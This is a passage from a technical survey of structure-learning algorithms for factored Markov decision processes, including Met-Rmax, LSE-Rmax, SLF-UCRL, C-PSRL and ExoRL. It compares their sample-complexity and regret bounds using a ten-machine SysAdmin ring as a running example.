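For {3, 4} and {4, 7}, g is 0.2 whenever machine 4 is up, so about 340 disagreements are enough to rule out {4, 7}, even with a failure probability of 0.05 divided among all 44 wrong pairs.

To bound the total, suppose two predictions differ by more than ε. The true pair's prediction must then differ from at least one of them by more than ε/2, so each "I don't know" caused by a disagreement adds to the count between the true pair and some wrong one. There are k − 1 such counts, and each stops at the threshold. The total number of "I don't know" answers is therefore at most

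$$O\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\zeta_i$$

where ζ_i is the number that candidate i needs to learn its own table, to an accuracy of ε/8.

The sum can be the larger part. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for one machine and one action, eliminating the 44 wrong pairs would take at most about 240,000 answers of "I don't know" if the tables were exact. Filling all 180 rows of the candidates' tables to an accuracy of 0.0125 could take about 5.1 million. Both figures are worst cases, since one step normally updates all 45 tables.

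Exploration can also reveal which machine is the parent in cases like the earlier log, where machines 6 and 7 always had the same status. When the algorithm returns "I don't know" for a state where only one of them is up, the planner will try to reach that state. If no policy can reach such a state, the learner will never find out which machine is the parent, but the answer can't affect its reward.

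### Why the cost grows with k

When the number of candidate pairs rose from 45 to 4,950, a learner with an evenly spread log needed only 1.7 times as many records. The same increase raises the elimination bound from about 240,000 to about 46 million.

In an evenly spread log, each record tests most of the candidates at once, but KWIK inputs can arrive in an order that tests only one at a time. Suppose there are k forecasters and k − 1 types of day. For i < k, forecaster i gives a 0.6 probability of rain on days of type i and 0.5 on all others, while forecaster k always gives 0.5. The environment presents days of type 1 until the learner is ready to predict, then days of type 2, and so on. Data on one type don't reveal the probability on another, and with ε = 0.04 no prediction is close enough to both 0.5 and 0.6, so the learner has to collect data on each type separately.

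Diuk and colleagues use an argument of this kind to prove a lower bound of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). Their construction forces the learner to reject the wrong candidates one by one, and each rejection is as hard as finding the better of two slot machines. So for the general forecasting problem, no algorithm can improve on the first term of their upper bound by more than a constant factor.

The lower bound doesn't prove that a learner in a factored MDP needs this many samples. It allows arbitrary candidates and arbitrary inputs, whereas candidate parent sets overlap heavily. In the ring, a step on which machine 4 is up provides evidence against many wrong pairs at once. However, an optimistic planner samples states unevenly, because it moves on to another unknown context as soon as it has resolved one.

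### Met-Rmax

Met-Rmax replaces the union test in SLF-Rmax with the adaptive k-meteorologists algorithm. In the ring it runs 110 copies of that algorithm, one for each pair of machine and action, with 45 candidates in each. By the published bounds, this cuts the number of samples needed to find the structure from order d^(2m) to order d^m, a factor of 45 for ten machines and 4,950 for a hundred. By the closer count above, the number of samples the union test needs already grows with k, and the improvement comes mainly from needing about W^m contexts per candidate instead of W^(2m).

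For two-valued variables, Diuk and colleagues bound the number of steps on which Met-Rmax's policy is more than ε below the optimum by

$$O\left(\frac{d^{\,m+3}\,|A|\,m}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\ln\frac{d|A|}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

For the ten-machine ring with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε equal to 10% of the highest possible value, the fraction alone is about 2 trillion. The learner must also choose ε in advance. Rosenberg and Mansour note that no structure-learning algorithm published between 2007 and 2017 came with a regret bound.

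Diuk and colleagues compared Met-Rmax with SLF-Rmax and with factored Rmax, which received the true parents. One problem was stock trading with three sectors of two stocks each. The other was a two-way ring of eight machines, in which each machine has three parents. A running machine fails with probability 0.05, plus 0.3 for each neighbour that is down, and each reboot costs one unit of reward. They chose the number of visits after which a table row counts as known separately for each algorithm:

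| Algorithm | Stock trading | Eight-machine ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factored Rmax (parents given) | 10 visits | 30 visits |
| SLF-Rmax | 20 visits | 30 visits |
| Met-Rmax | 7 visits | 50 visits |

On the stock problem, over 4,000 steps and ten repetitions, Met-Rmax collected as much reward as factored Rmax, to within the margin of error, and SLF-Rmax took longer to reach a near-optimal policy. On the ring, over 140,000 steps, factored Rmax learned fastest, and Met-Rmax was much faster than SLF-Rmax.

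The threshold of 7 was the smallest value in a coarse search at which Met-Rmax converged to an optimal policy. After seven visits, an estimate of a probability of 0.5 is typically off by 0.19, so these runs are far outside the theorem's conditions. They suggest that a planner can often choose well with a very rough model.

The candidates can also be something other than parent sets. In the same paper, a Lego robot drove over a surface on which commands had different effects in different areas. Four artificial sensors each divided the surface into terrains, and only one division matched the real effects. The SCRAM-Rmax algorithm treated the sensors as forecasters, identified the right one, and reached the same policy as a robot given that sensor from the start, with a reward of about 0.75 per episode. A robot that combined all four sensors also learned the best policy eventually, but its total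 reward had fallen below −28 by then because it had to learn the effects separately for every combination of terrains.

### Learning without a limit on the number of parents

SLF-Rmax and Met-Rmax both need a limit m on the number of parents. If m is too small, the true parents are not among the candidates, and if it is too large, the sample complexity rises steeply. *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs without Knowledge of the Transition Function's In-Degree* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2011) introduced LSE-Rmax, which needs no such limit. It compares models of increasing size and keeps the smallest one that no larger model significantly improves on.

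The simpler version assumes that the learner knows an order in which the true parents come first. For machine 4, the order might be its own status, then its left neighbour, then its right neighbour, and so on outwards. The learner doesn't know where to stop. For each size j, it finds the context in which adding the next variable changes the predicted probability most, and compares this change with

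$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2c_j}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2c_{j+1}}}$$

Here c_j and c_{j+1} are the visits to that context before and after the split, and ρ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Hoeffding's inequality supplies both terms. With the 1,200 evenly spread records from the earlier log and ρ = 0.01, the comparisons for machine 4 are:

| Variable added | Largest change in prediction | Threshold |
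| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine 4 | 0.315 | 0.113 |
| Machine 3 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Machine 5 | below 0.05, typically | about 0.23 |

The learner keeps machines 4 and 3. With only 600 records, the threshold for machine 3 would be 0.227, and the learner would keep only machine 4 until it had more data.

It checks every larger parent-set size, not just the next one, so it can detect exclusive-or dependence, where adding the first parent changes nothing but adding the second does.

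When no such order is known, LSE-Rmax considers every set of variables and accepts the smallest one whose prediction does not change significantly under any sequence of added variables. This takes a lot of computation, because even ignoring the order of the additions, there are about 58,000 combinations of a set and an extension for ten variables and about 200 trillion for thirty.

The data requirement grows as well. A wrong set can pass unless the learner has enough data on its union with the true parents, so it needs visits to contexts of up to 2m variables, much as SLF-Rmax does. Leaving out logarithms, the two bounds on the number of steps are

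$$\frac{d^4 m^3 |A|\, W^m T^3}{\varepsilon^7} \;\text{ with a known order,} \qquad \binom{d}{2m}\frac{d^5 m^2 |A|\, W^{2m} T^3}{\varepsilon^7} \;\text{ without one,}$$

where T is the planning horizon. For the ten-machine ring, the order is worth a factor of 4,200.

A learner that acts on the smallest adequate model might also settle on one that is too small, because its policy never visits the states that would expose the mistake. LSE-Rmax therefore interrupts its normal behaviour at intervals to explore. Each time, it picks a random number j and plans as if every state-action pair containing a rarely visited combination of j variables gave the highest reward.

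### The condition on the planning horizon

The guarantee for LSE-Rmax requires an assumption about T instead of knowledge of m. If a planner's model lacks even one true parent of one variable under one action, the resulting T-step policy must earn an average reward more than 3ε below the optimum from every starting state. Under this assumption, a learner that performs near-optimally must have found all the parents.

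The condition is very restrictive, and it fails on the ring at every horizon. Reboots are free there and never lower any machine's chance of being up, so the administrator never gains by doing nothing. A model can be correct except that, under "do nothing", it predicts machine 4 as if machine 3 were always down. This model is missing machine 3 as a parent of machine 4, but the error only makes doing nothing look worse, so the planner still finds an optimal policy.

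(The theorem also requires every policy to be able to reach every state from every other. The ring violates this, because a policy that always reboots machine 3 never sees it down again. Giving each reboot a 1% chance of failure would fix that problem but not the one above.)

More generally, the condition fails whenever some parent does not affect the best decisions, for example when a variable has parents but does not influence the reward.

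Chakraborty and Stone argue that guessing a large T is safer than guessing a large m, because their bound is polynomial in T and exponential in m. Doubling T multiplies the bound by only eight. A larger T helps when the harm from a missing parent appears slowly, but no T is large enough when a missing parent causes no harm. They also expect good results when the condition holds only for the most important parents. This is plausible, since the learner can safely miss a parent that makes no difference to the policy, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Guo and Brunskill's later algorithm addresses it more directly by combining structure learning without a known m with a search for the variables that matter to the reward.

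Their own experiments give similar evidence. On the stock-trading problem, LSE-Rmax had the correct structure for almost 85% of the variables within 1,000 steps, and from then on it followed the optimal policy in all 50 runs. If any of the remaining structures lacked a parent, the condition didn't hold there.

LSE-Rmax earned about as much reward as factored Rmax on this problem and significantly more than Met-Rmax. In the 2009 result, however, Met-Rmax also matched factored Rmax. Chakraborty and Stone used their own implementation of Met-Rmax, with the visit threshold from the 2009 paper, and ran 50 repetitions instead of ten. The difference may come from the implementation, or ten runs may have been too few to show a gap.

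On the eight-machine ring, LSE-Rmax found the correct parents in about 400 steps and again clearly outperformed Met-Rmax. But it was given an order in which nearer neighbours come first, and the fact that all machines share the same structure. That order leaves only nine possible parent sets for each machine, whereas Met-Rmax, as published, chooses among 56 sets of three.

In both experiments, Chakraborty and Stone ran LSE-Rmax without exploratory phases, with a tuned visit threshold and ρ set to 0.99. The proof requires ρ to be very small because each comparison is guaranteed to be reliable only with probability 1 − ρ, which is 1% at this setting. The results support the idea of comparing models of increasing size, but they don't test the theorem.

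### Choosing actions to learn the structure

All the algorithms so far explore to earn more reward later. The algorithm in Jonsson and Barto's *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Markov Decision Processes* (2007) instead chooses actions only to learn the structure quickly. Earlier methods for active learning of Bayesian networks set some variables to chosen values and sampled the rest. An administrator can't put the ring in an arbitrary state, but can choose the next action, and therefore which action's network the next record will help to learn.

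The algorithm grows a decision tree for each variable and action, much like SPITI, and uses the BIC score or a Bayesian score to decide on splits. It considers splitting a leaf only when there are enough records for each value of every candidate variable. If machine 3 has nearly always been up in a leaf's records, it can take a long time to collect enough records of it being down, so the algorithm tries to keep these counts even.

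The algorithm measures evenness by entropy, which is highest when all values are equally common. Suppose machine 3 is down now. In the records for "reboot machine 5", machine 3 was up 40 times and down 10 times, so rebooting machine 5 would make these counts more even and raise their entropy by 0.030 bits. In the records for "reboot machine 6", machine 3 was up 10 times and down 40 times, so rebooting machine 6 would lower the entropy of those counts by 0.008 bits. The algorithm adds up such changes over all the trees and candidate variables and takes the action with the largest total increase. It also acts at random 30% of the time in the first experiment below and 60% of the time in the other two.

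Jonsson and Barto knew the true trees, so they could count how many of the correct splits the algorithm found:

| Task | Correct splits to find | Repetitions | Chosen actions compared with random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee delivery, 6 two-valued variables | 7 | 100 | Faster |
| Taxi | 21 | 25 | Faster, with a reduced penalty |
| Factory vehicle, 75,000 states | 162 | 5 | Slower |

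On Taxi, the standard BIC penalty for larger trees was too strict, so the algorithm missed many of the true splits. After Jonsson and Barto reduced the penalty to a tenth, it found all 21 with either way of choosing actions. They picked that value by trying penalties in steps of 0.05, which required knowing the true splits.

On the factory task, neither Jonsson and Barto's rule for choosing actions nor random actions came close to finding all 162 splits, even after 200 million steps. Part of the reason is probably that the algorithm discards a leaf's records each time it considers a split, whether or not it makes the split. Jonsson and Barto attribute their rule's poor performance relative to random actions to its looking only one action ahead. The rule balances the counts in the part of the factory where the vehicle is and may never move on to the rest. The Rmax algorithms avoid this by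 planning a route to unknown contexts, but a learner can do that only if it already has a rough model of how to get there.

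## Regret bounds when the parents are unknown

Rosenberg and Mansour published SLF-UCRL, the first structure-learning algorithm with a regret bound, which grows only like √T. The algorithm runs without resets and needs a limit m on the number of parents.

### Consistent parent sets

Like SLF-Rmax, SLF-UCRL compares each candidate parent set with larger sets. For a set of variables U, let N_U(v) be the number of visits to context v of U, and let P̂_U(w | v) be the observed frequency of the next value w after those visits. A candidate Z is consistent for a machine if, for every other candidate Z', every context v of their union and every next value w,

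$$\left|\hat P_{Z\cup Z'}(w \mid v) - \hat P_Z(w \mid v_Z)\right| \le 2\,\epsilon_{Z\cup Z'}(w \mid v)$$

where v_Z is the part of v that concerns Z. The margin at step t is

$$\epsilon_U(w \mid v) = \sqrt{\frac{18\,\hat P_U(w \mid v)\,\tau}{N_U(v)}} + \frac{18\,\tau}{N_U(v)}, \qquad \tau = \ln\frac{6dWLt}{\delta}$$

The margin shrinks as visits accumulate, so the learner doesn't have to fix a tolerance beforehand. It is also narrower for rare outcomes.

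With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never discards the true parent set of any machine, for the same reason as in SLF-Rmax.

Suppose {4, 7} is a candidate parent set for machine 4 of the ring, and all combinations of states and actions are equally common. When no machine is rebooted and machines 3 and 4 are both up, machine 4 goes down 10% of the time, but the estimate from {4, 7} is 30%. With δ = 0.05, that gap exceeds the doubled margin after about 12,000 visits to one such context of {3, 4, 7}. The three machines and 11 actions make 88 contexts, so this takes about a million steps. For the same wrong pair, the k-meteorologists algorithm needed about 340 disagreements.

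SLF-UCRL discards inconsistent candidate parent sets at the start of each episode, a period during which it follows one policy. An episode ends when visits to some context of a union of two candidate sets have doubled. Under the usual rule, an episode ends when visits to some complete state and action have doubled, which would make the regret bound depend on the number of states again.

The ring has nearly 50,000 contexts of this kind, and the visit count of each can double about 20 times in a million steps. The guaranteed limit on policy changes is therefore close to a million, or one per step. The real number should be much smaller, because many counts will double during the same episode.

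### One planning problem instead of 10^16

DORL, which knows the parents, plans in a model where the policy chooses a target state as well as an action. A learner that doesn't know the parents could build such a model for every combination of consistent parent sets and use the most favourable one. At first every pair is consistent, so on the ring the learner would need 45^10 models, or about 3.4 × 10^16, and would have to call the planner for each.

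SLF-UCRL builds a single model in which the policy picks an action, a target state and one consistent parent set for each machine at every step. The model shifts each machine's estimated probabilities for the chosen set towards the target, as DORL does. The policy could always pick the true sets, so the model's best average reward is at least the real system's as long as the margins hold.

This model is no longer usefully factored. If the policy can choose any pair for machine 4, any of the ten machines may affect machine 4's next state, so its local table would need all ten as parents.

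Rosenberg and Mansour get around this by stretching each step into 2 + log n smaller ones, where n is the number of state and action variables together and the logarithm is to base 2:

1. The policy makes its choices, and the model stores them as part of the state. It also copies all n variables into a separate workspace for each machine and each place in its parent set.
2. In each of the next log n steps, every workspace halves. It keeps one variable from each pair, so that the chosen variable is the last one left.
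3. The machines move to their next states. The values of the chosen parents are now in fixed places, where the local tables can find them.

To extract machine 7 from the ring's ten machines, for example, the workspace first keeps machine 7 over machine 8, then over the survivor of machines 5 and 6, and so on for four rounds. Each cell in these rounds needs only four parents: the two competing cells, the stored choice and a counter. Rosenberg and Mansour count m + 3 parents for the final step. The final table also depends on which set the policy chose, which their count seems to omit, but the number is small either way.

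The enlarged model is only polynomially larger than the original, but it can still be much larger. For the ring, their formula gives 1,361 state variables instead of ten when the action is treated as an eleventh variable and the parents of the ten reward terms are also unknown. Planning by variable elimination may be difficult in this model because every workspace starts with a copy of the whole state.

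The number of combined actions is also very large, about 3.8 × 10^20 on the ring, so a second version of the algorithm makes the choices one at a time, as NFA-DORL does.

### Where the extra regret comes from

The worst-case regret of SLF-UCRL is of order

$$\binom{n}{m}\, d\, D\, \sqrt{W L^2\, T}$$

up to logarithms, where D is the diameter. This is larger than DORL's bound for known parents by a factor of C(n, m)√L, where C(n, m) is the number of candidate sets.

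The √L comes from the consistency test. Suppose the policy picks a wrong set Z for machine 4. Both Z and the true set passed the test, so both predictions are close to that of their union, and therefore to each other. How close they are depends on how often the union's current context has been visited. The union can contain 2m variables, so it can have L² contexts instead of L.

The factor C(n, m) appears because the proof adds up these errors for every set at every step, even though the policy picks only one set per machine at each step.

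A closer count removes part of this factor. Let T_Z be the number of steps on which the policy picks Z for a given machine, so that these numbers add up to T. By the same counting argument as for known parents, the steps with Z contribute at most on the order of L√T_Z, before the factors for D and W. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_Z L\sqrt{T_Z} \;\le\; L\sqrt{\binom{n}{m}\,T}$$

which has the square root of C(n, m) in place of C(n, m) itself. The difference matters on the ring. The following figures treat the action as a known parent and allow for overlaps between candidate pairs:

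| What the learner uses | Regret bound on the ring |
| --- | --- |
| Known parents | 94 D√T |
| Unknown parents, closer count | 1,130 D√T |
| No structure (flat) | 3,400 D√T |
| Unknown parents, published count | 7,500 D√T |

By the published count, a learner with ten machines would have a better regret guarantee if it ignored the structure. The factored bound becomes smaller at twelve machines, and at thirty it is smaller by a factor of about 15,000.

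Rosenberg and Mansour believe that something like the k-meteorologists algorithm could remove the √L, but say it is highly unclear how to fit it into a regret-minimising algorithm. They consider it an important open problem whether the factor C(n, m) is needed. Partial knowledge of the structure already lowers the regret bound, because the sum covers only the candidate sets the learner can't rule out beforehand.

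They also sketch a method that does without the limit m. The learner plans with a guess for m and with twice that guess, and doubles the guess if the two plans' values differ by more than ε. The method relies on Chakraborty and Stone's assumption that a missing parent always reduces the value of the plan, and that assumption fails on the ring.

### Experiments on small networks

Rosenberg and Mansour tested SLF-UCRL on SysAdmin rings of four, five and six machines and on a three-legged network of four. These problems are small, with 80 to 448 state-action pairs. They gave the algorithm the parents of the rewards but not those of the machines. Over ten runs, its regret was close to that of UCRL-Factored, which was given all the parents, and well below that of a flat learner. Giving it the parents of some machines reduced its regret further.

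On the four-machine ring, the published regret bound is about six times the flat bound, so the experiments went much better than the theorem suggests. They also differed from the theorem in two ways.

First, the learner discarded all the wrong sets within about 20,000 steps on that ring, which would be unlikely with the published margins. With those margins, a context needs about 770 visits before it can rule out anything. A union of two pairs has at least 40 contexts there, so each gets at most 500 visits on average. Rosenberg and Mansour mention adjusting the elimination threshold by a factor of ten between experiments, so they probably used much narrower margins throughout. Second, they solved the optimistic model by going through all its states, so the construction with 2 + log n steps remains untested.

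### Does not knowing the parents have an unavoidable cost?

As of 2021, no lower bound showed that not knowing the parents must increase regret. Rosenberg and Mansour's lower bound applies to a learner that knows the parents, and they left open how to extend it to unknown structure. Later work has given partial answers for simpler problems.

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, study a problem with a single step per round. The learner sets up to b of n variables to values of its choice and receives a reward that depends on k of them. It doesn't know which k. They prove that the regret over T rounds is at least of order

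$$\sqrt{T \max\left((W-1)^k\,\frac{\binom{n}{k}}{\binom{b}{k}},\; W^k\right)}$$

even for a learner that knows how all the other variables affect one another. A learner that knows the k parents can achieve √(W^k T).

If the learner can set all the variables (b = n), not knowing the parents increases the regret by at most logarithmic factors. Suppose the reward depends on three of a hundred two-valued variables. A random setting gives all three their best values with probability 1/8, whichever three they are, so 37 random settings include an optimal one with probability above 99%. The learner can treat these 37 settings as the arms of a bandit and look for the best one, without considering any of the 161,700 possible parent sets.

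If the learner can set only three variables at a time, the unavoidable regret is about 142 times what it would be with known parents. This regret depends on the square root of the number of candidate sets, as in the closer count for SLF-UCRL.

This problem can be written as a factored MDP in which the learner sets the variables in one step and collects the reward in the next, so unknown parents can raise the unavoidable regret in a factored MDP. But the learner in this example has over a million actions, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of systems with few actions, such as the ring.

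*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret for a different kind of missing information. In its examples, nearly all of the S states have a hidden label that determines which of two actions is better there. Every learner has regret of at least √(HST)/300 on some example, whereas a learner that knows the labels has regret of order H√T, up to logarithmic factors. The difficulty comes from the number of possible labellings, whose logarithm is proportional to S. The logarithm of the ring's 45^10 structures is only 38, so there is no reason to expect that not knowing the parents increases regret as much.

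The best evidence that the price can be modest comes from posterior sampling. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that already knows some of the parents, such as a doctor who knows that diabetes affects glucose levels. Their algorithm, C-PSRL, adds one step to posterior sampling: before drawing the local tables, it draws a parent set for each variable according to its current probability. If the learner knows at least q parents of every variable, its regret over K episodes, averaged over the prior, is of order

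$$\left(H^{5/2}\,W^{1+m/2}\,d + \sqrt{H\,2^{\,n-q}}\right)\sqrt{K}$$

The first term is the regret from learning the tables, and the second is the regret from learning the parents. The number of candidate sets multiplies the whole of SLF-UCRL's bound, but here it appears only in the second term.

The number of candidate parent sets for one variable is at most 2^(n−q), but this limit is loose, and an earlier line of the proof uses the exact number. For a ring of thirty machines whose only known parent is the action, the exact number is 466, while 2^(n−q) is about a billion. Each additional known parent keeps reducing only the second term of the regret bound, although Mutti and colleagues' summary of the regret as √(K/2^q) suggests that it keeps reducing the whole bound.

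In the experiments, C-PSRL started with two known parents of each variable. On random factored MDPs with six state variables, its regret over 500 episodes was close to that of posterior sampling with all the parents known, and much lower than that of flat posterior sampling. On a 5 × 5 Taxi grid, it found a good policy, while the regret of flat posterior sampling was still growing at a constant rate after 400 episodes. The regret bound requires an exact planner. It holds on average over systems drawn from the prior, so it doesn't cover a learner whose prior is wrong.

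### Low regret without the true graph

SLF-UCRL can achieve low regret without finding the true parents. Suppose machine 3 earns so much more than the others that the best policy is to reboot it at every step. Machine 3 is then always up, and {4, 7} predicts machine 4 just as well as {3, 4} does. The learner never collects the data that would rule out {4, 7}, but this doesn't increase its regret. For the contexts it hasn't tried, with machine 3 down, the optimistic model gives machine 4 the best outcomes the data allow. If the best policy in that model still keeps machine 3 up, the learner has no reason to explore those contexts. The wrong parent set would matter only if the rewards changed and machine 3 was no longer worth keeping up.

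Finding the parents can even conflict with earning reward. Shahverdikondori and colleagues construct a system in which the variables the learner doesn't set are all 1 if the k parents of the reward are all 1, and all 0 otherwise. The reward averages 1 if the learner sets those k parents to 1, and 0 otherwise. The best action therefore makes every variable 1, so its outcome doesn't show which variables are the parents. To find out, the learner has to try setting other groups of variables, which earns nothing. For its probability of naming the wrong parents to fall exponentially with T, its regret must grow in proportion to T.

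They point out that this example is deliberately extreme. If every variable occasionally takes each of its values regardless of the learner's actions, the best policy also produces informative data, so the conflict is weaker. The ring is closer to this case because its machines keep failing on their own.

In experiments with eight three-valued variables and one parent, two algorithms that never try to identify the parent had less than a twentieth of the regret of a method that identifies it first. Both algorithms were modified to reuse each observation for several actions, which can lead to high regret on some problems.

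Under a further assumption, a low-regret learner finds something like the true graph. Mutti and colleagues show that if leaving out any true parent lowers the optimal value by more than ε, a graph chosen at random from a long enough run of C-PSRL probably contains all the true parents. It may also contain false parents, because an unnecessary parent doesn't make the policy worse. Taken literally, the assumption fails on the ring, since a model in which machine 4 ignores its neighbour and never fails has a higher optimal value than the true model.

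### When only a few variables matter

A learner may also record many variables irrelevant to its task. Suppose the log of the ten-machine ring includes 990 quantities such as the weather and the traffic outside. SLF-UCRL would try to learn the parents of all 1,000 variables.

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, call such variables exogenous. In their model, an unknown set of at most k variables determines the reward and may respond to actions. The others evolve independently of these k and of the actions:

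$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P_{\text{en}}(s'_{\text{en}} \mid s_{\text{en}}, a)\; P_{\text{ex}}(s'_{\text{ex}} \mid s_{\text{ex}})$$

The exogenous variables can depend on one another in any way, including within a step. An exogenous variable may therefore have hundreds of parents, which rules out the usual algorithms for factored MDPs.

A simple solution is to run a flat learner on every set of k variables and keep the best policy, but the number of episodes then grows like d^k. Their algorithm, ExoRL, needs at most on the order of

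$$|A|\,W^{3k} H^2 (W^k + H^2)\,k^3 \ln\frac{dW|A|H}{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\right)$$

episodes. Here η is a lower limit on the probability of reaching any reachable state of the k relevant variables, under the best policy for reaching it. The total number of variables d appears only in the logarithm. For the ring with 100-step episodes and δ = 0.05, going from 10 variables to 1,000 raises the bound by only about 35%.

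ExoRL first collects policies that together reach every state of the relevant variables, then uses them to learn how to earn reward. Using an exogenous variable never helps a policy reach these states. If a policy that depends on machine 3 and the weather reaches some state of the ring, another that depends only on machine 3 does at least as well. So ExoRL finds its policies by searching for the smallest set of variables sufficient to reach every state. This set can't contain the weather, because dropping it would give a smaller set that works equally well. With finite data, a penalty for each added variable has the same effect.

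The learner thus never has to decide whether a variable is exogenous. Deciding this could take a very large amount of data if actions affected the variable only slightly.

ExoRL goes through all sets of up to k variables, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten among 1,000. The factor W^(3k) is about a billion for the ring, so the bound is far above what a learner would need if it knew the relevant variables. Efroni and colleagues note that converting their result directly gives regret of order T^(2/3), and they leave √T regret as an open problem.

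This split also counts the room temperature among the k relevant variables if it depends on how many machines are running, even if it affects nothing else. But Guo and Brunskill's algorithm, FS-EE, lets the learner ignore such a variable. It guesses a number of parents K, starting at 1, and plans routes to combinations of 2K variable values that it has rarely seen. If it doesn't arrive in the expected time, one of its parent sets must be wrong. It then compares each candidate set with larger ones, ignores the variables for which it rejects every candidate, and learns to act with the rest.

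The learner has to reconsider these variables every time K increases. Guo and Brunskill give an example with a switch that has five parents and is almost always off. With K = 3, the learner can't predict the switch or work out how to turn it on, so it can't tell whether the switch affects anything else. They therefore assume that for any inadequate parent set, some set of at most twice the size gives noticeably different predictions. Their guarantee depends on this assumption, and counts only the parents of the necessary variables.

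More recent work considers variables that the learner can't influence but needs to know about, such as demand in a warehouse. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove that the leading term of the regret depends on the number of states of these variables alone, and that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If the stock level follows from the order and the demand by a known rule, each day's demand shows what every other order would have led to. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) examines whether a learner in such a system needs to explore at all.

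*Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when the learner can't observe exogenous variables such as demand, learning is as hard as in general linear mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions with unknown weights. In the paper's experiments, algorithms that observed these variables had consistently lower regret.

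## When the factorisation is only approximately true

In a real server room, every machine may slightly affect every other through heat, network traffic or shared power. A complete list of parents would then contain all ten machines, so a learner can keep its tables small only by leaving out some real effects.

### When a weak parent is worth including

Suppose that in some context a machine stays up with probability 0.91 if a candidate parent is up and 0.89 if the parent is down. The parent is up half the time, and the learner has visited the context N times.

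If the learner includes the parent, it splits the visits into two groups of N/2. Each estimated frequency is right on average and has variance 2v/N, where v = p(1 − p) is about 0.09. If it leaves the parent out, it pools the visits, which halves the variance to v/N. But the pooled estimate settles at 0.90, which is wrong by half the shift e = 0.02 whichever value the parent has. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this systematic error, so including the parent helps only if

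$$\frac{2v}{N} < \frac{v}{N} + \frac{e^2}{4}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad N > \frac{4v}{e^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.09}{0.02^2} = 900$$

With fewer than 900 visits, the false model predicts better than the true one. At 900 visits, the learner's estimate of the shift has a standard error of 0.02, as large as the shift itself, so the estimate isn't yet precise enough to show whether the parent matters. BIC requires stronger evidence than squared error does, and would typically admit this parent only after about 7,000 visits.

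Several weak parents together need many more visits to be worth including. If k of them each shift the probability by 0.02 and their effects add up, including them all splits the visits into 2^k groups, while leaving them all out adds only k times the squared error of leaving out one. The threshold becomes about 900 × (2^k − 1)/k visits, which is about 29,000 for the eight machines in the ring other than machine 4 and its left neighbour.

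### Two kinds of error

Lu and colleagues developed a theory of such choices for a learner with a simulator. The learner first picks a factorisation scheme, which groups the variables into components and gives each component a short list of parents. It then estimates a table for each component and multiplies them as if the product formula were exact. Writing s'_k for the next values of the variables in component k, the error in the probability of a next state has two parts:

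$$\underbrace{P(s' \mid s,a) - \prod_k P_k(s'_k \mid s,a)}_{\text{ignored correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\prod_k P_k(s'_k \mid s,a) - \prod_k P_k(s'_k \mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(k)},a)}_{\text{ignored dependence}}$$

The weak parent above is an example of ignored dependence. As an example of ignored correlation, suppose two machines each fail 10% of the time, but power cuts make both fail together 5% of the time instead of the 1% expected under independence. The product formula is wrong by 0.04 for each of the four joint outcomes, an L1 error of 0.16. Adding parents from the current state can't fix this if that state doesn't help predict the power cuts. The learner would have to put the two machines in one component. For machines 3 and 4 of the ring, that component has three parents and 88 contexts with three free numbers each, so it needs 264 numbers, while two separate tables need 88.

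When the learner samples a component, it sets every variable outside that component's parent list to a default value. This is a poor choice when the list omits a weak parent. If the default is "down", the learner estimates 0.89 and is wrong by 0.02 whenever the parent is up, twice the error of the pooled estimate. Setting the omitted variables at random would avoid this without any extra queries.

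### Sampling several components with one query

If two components have no parents in common, one query can serve both, because the simulator can set each component's parents to any context independently. Lu and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each component and an edge between any two that share a parent. They then colour the graph so that connected nodes have different colours, and components with the same colour form a group. Each group needs only as many distinct queries as there are contexts for the member with the most. Finding the grouping that needs the fewest queries is NP-complete, but good heuristics exist for graph colouring.

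When a few colours are enough, the total therefore falls from the sum of all the component sizes towards the size of the largest one. Neighbouring machines in the ring share a parent, but no two odd-numbered machines do, and no two even-numbered machines do, so two colours are enough. Each colour needs four states, which makes eight states per action and 88 queries for all 11 actions. A ring of a hundred machines also needs eight states per action.

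However, if the action counts as an ordinary parent, all the machines share it. The ring then needs ten colours and 440 queries, which is the full sum again. A power supply that affected every machine would have the same effect.

Disjoint parents are sufficient for sharing queries but not necessary. The four starting states described earlier cover the ring in 44 queries. Six states are enough even for a learner that doesn't know which two machines are the parents. In the first state, all ten machines are down. In the other five, each machine is up in a different set of three states, which is possible because there are ten ways to choose three states from five. Any two of these sets overlap but aren't identical, so any two machines are both up in at least one state, and each is up in some state where the other is down. Together with the first state, this gives every pair all four combinations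 of up and down. Trying each of the 11 actions in all six states takes 66 queries.

### The guarantee

Let C be the number of distinct queries after grouping. The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated optimal value of every state and action is within ε + B of the truth once the number of samples reaches the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\ln\frac{SA}{\delta}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad B = \frac{\gamma\,\Delta_P}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\Delta_R}{1-\gamma}$$

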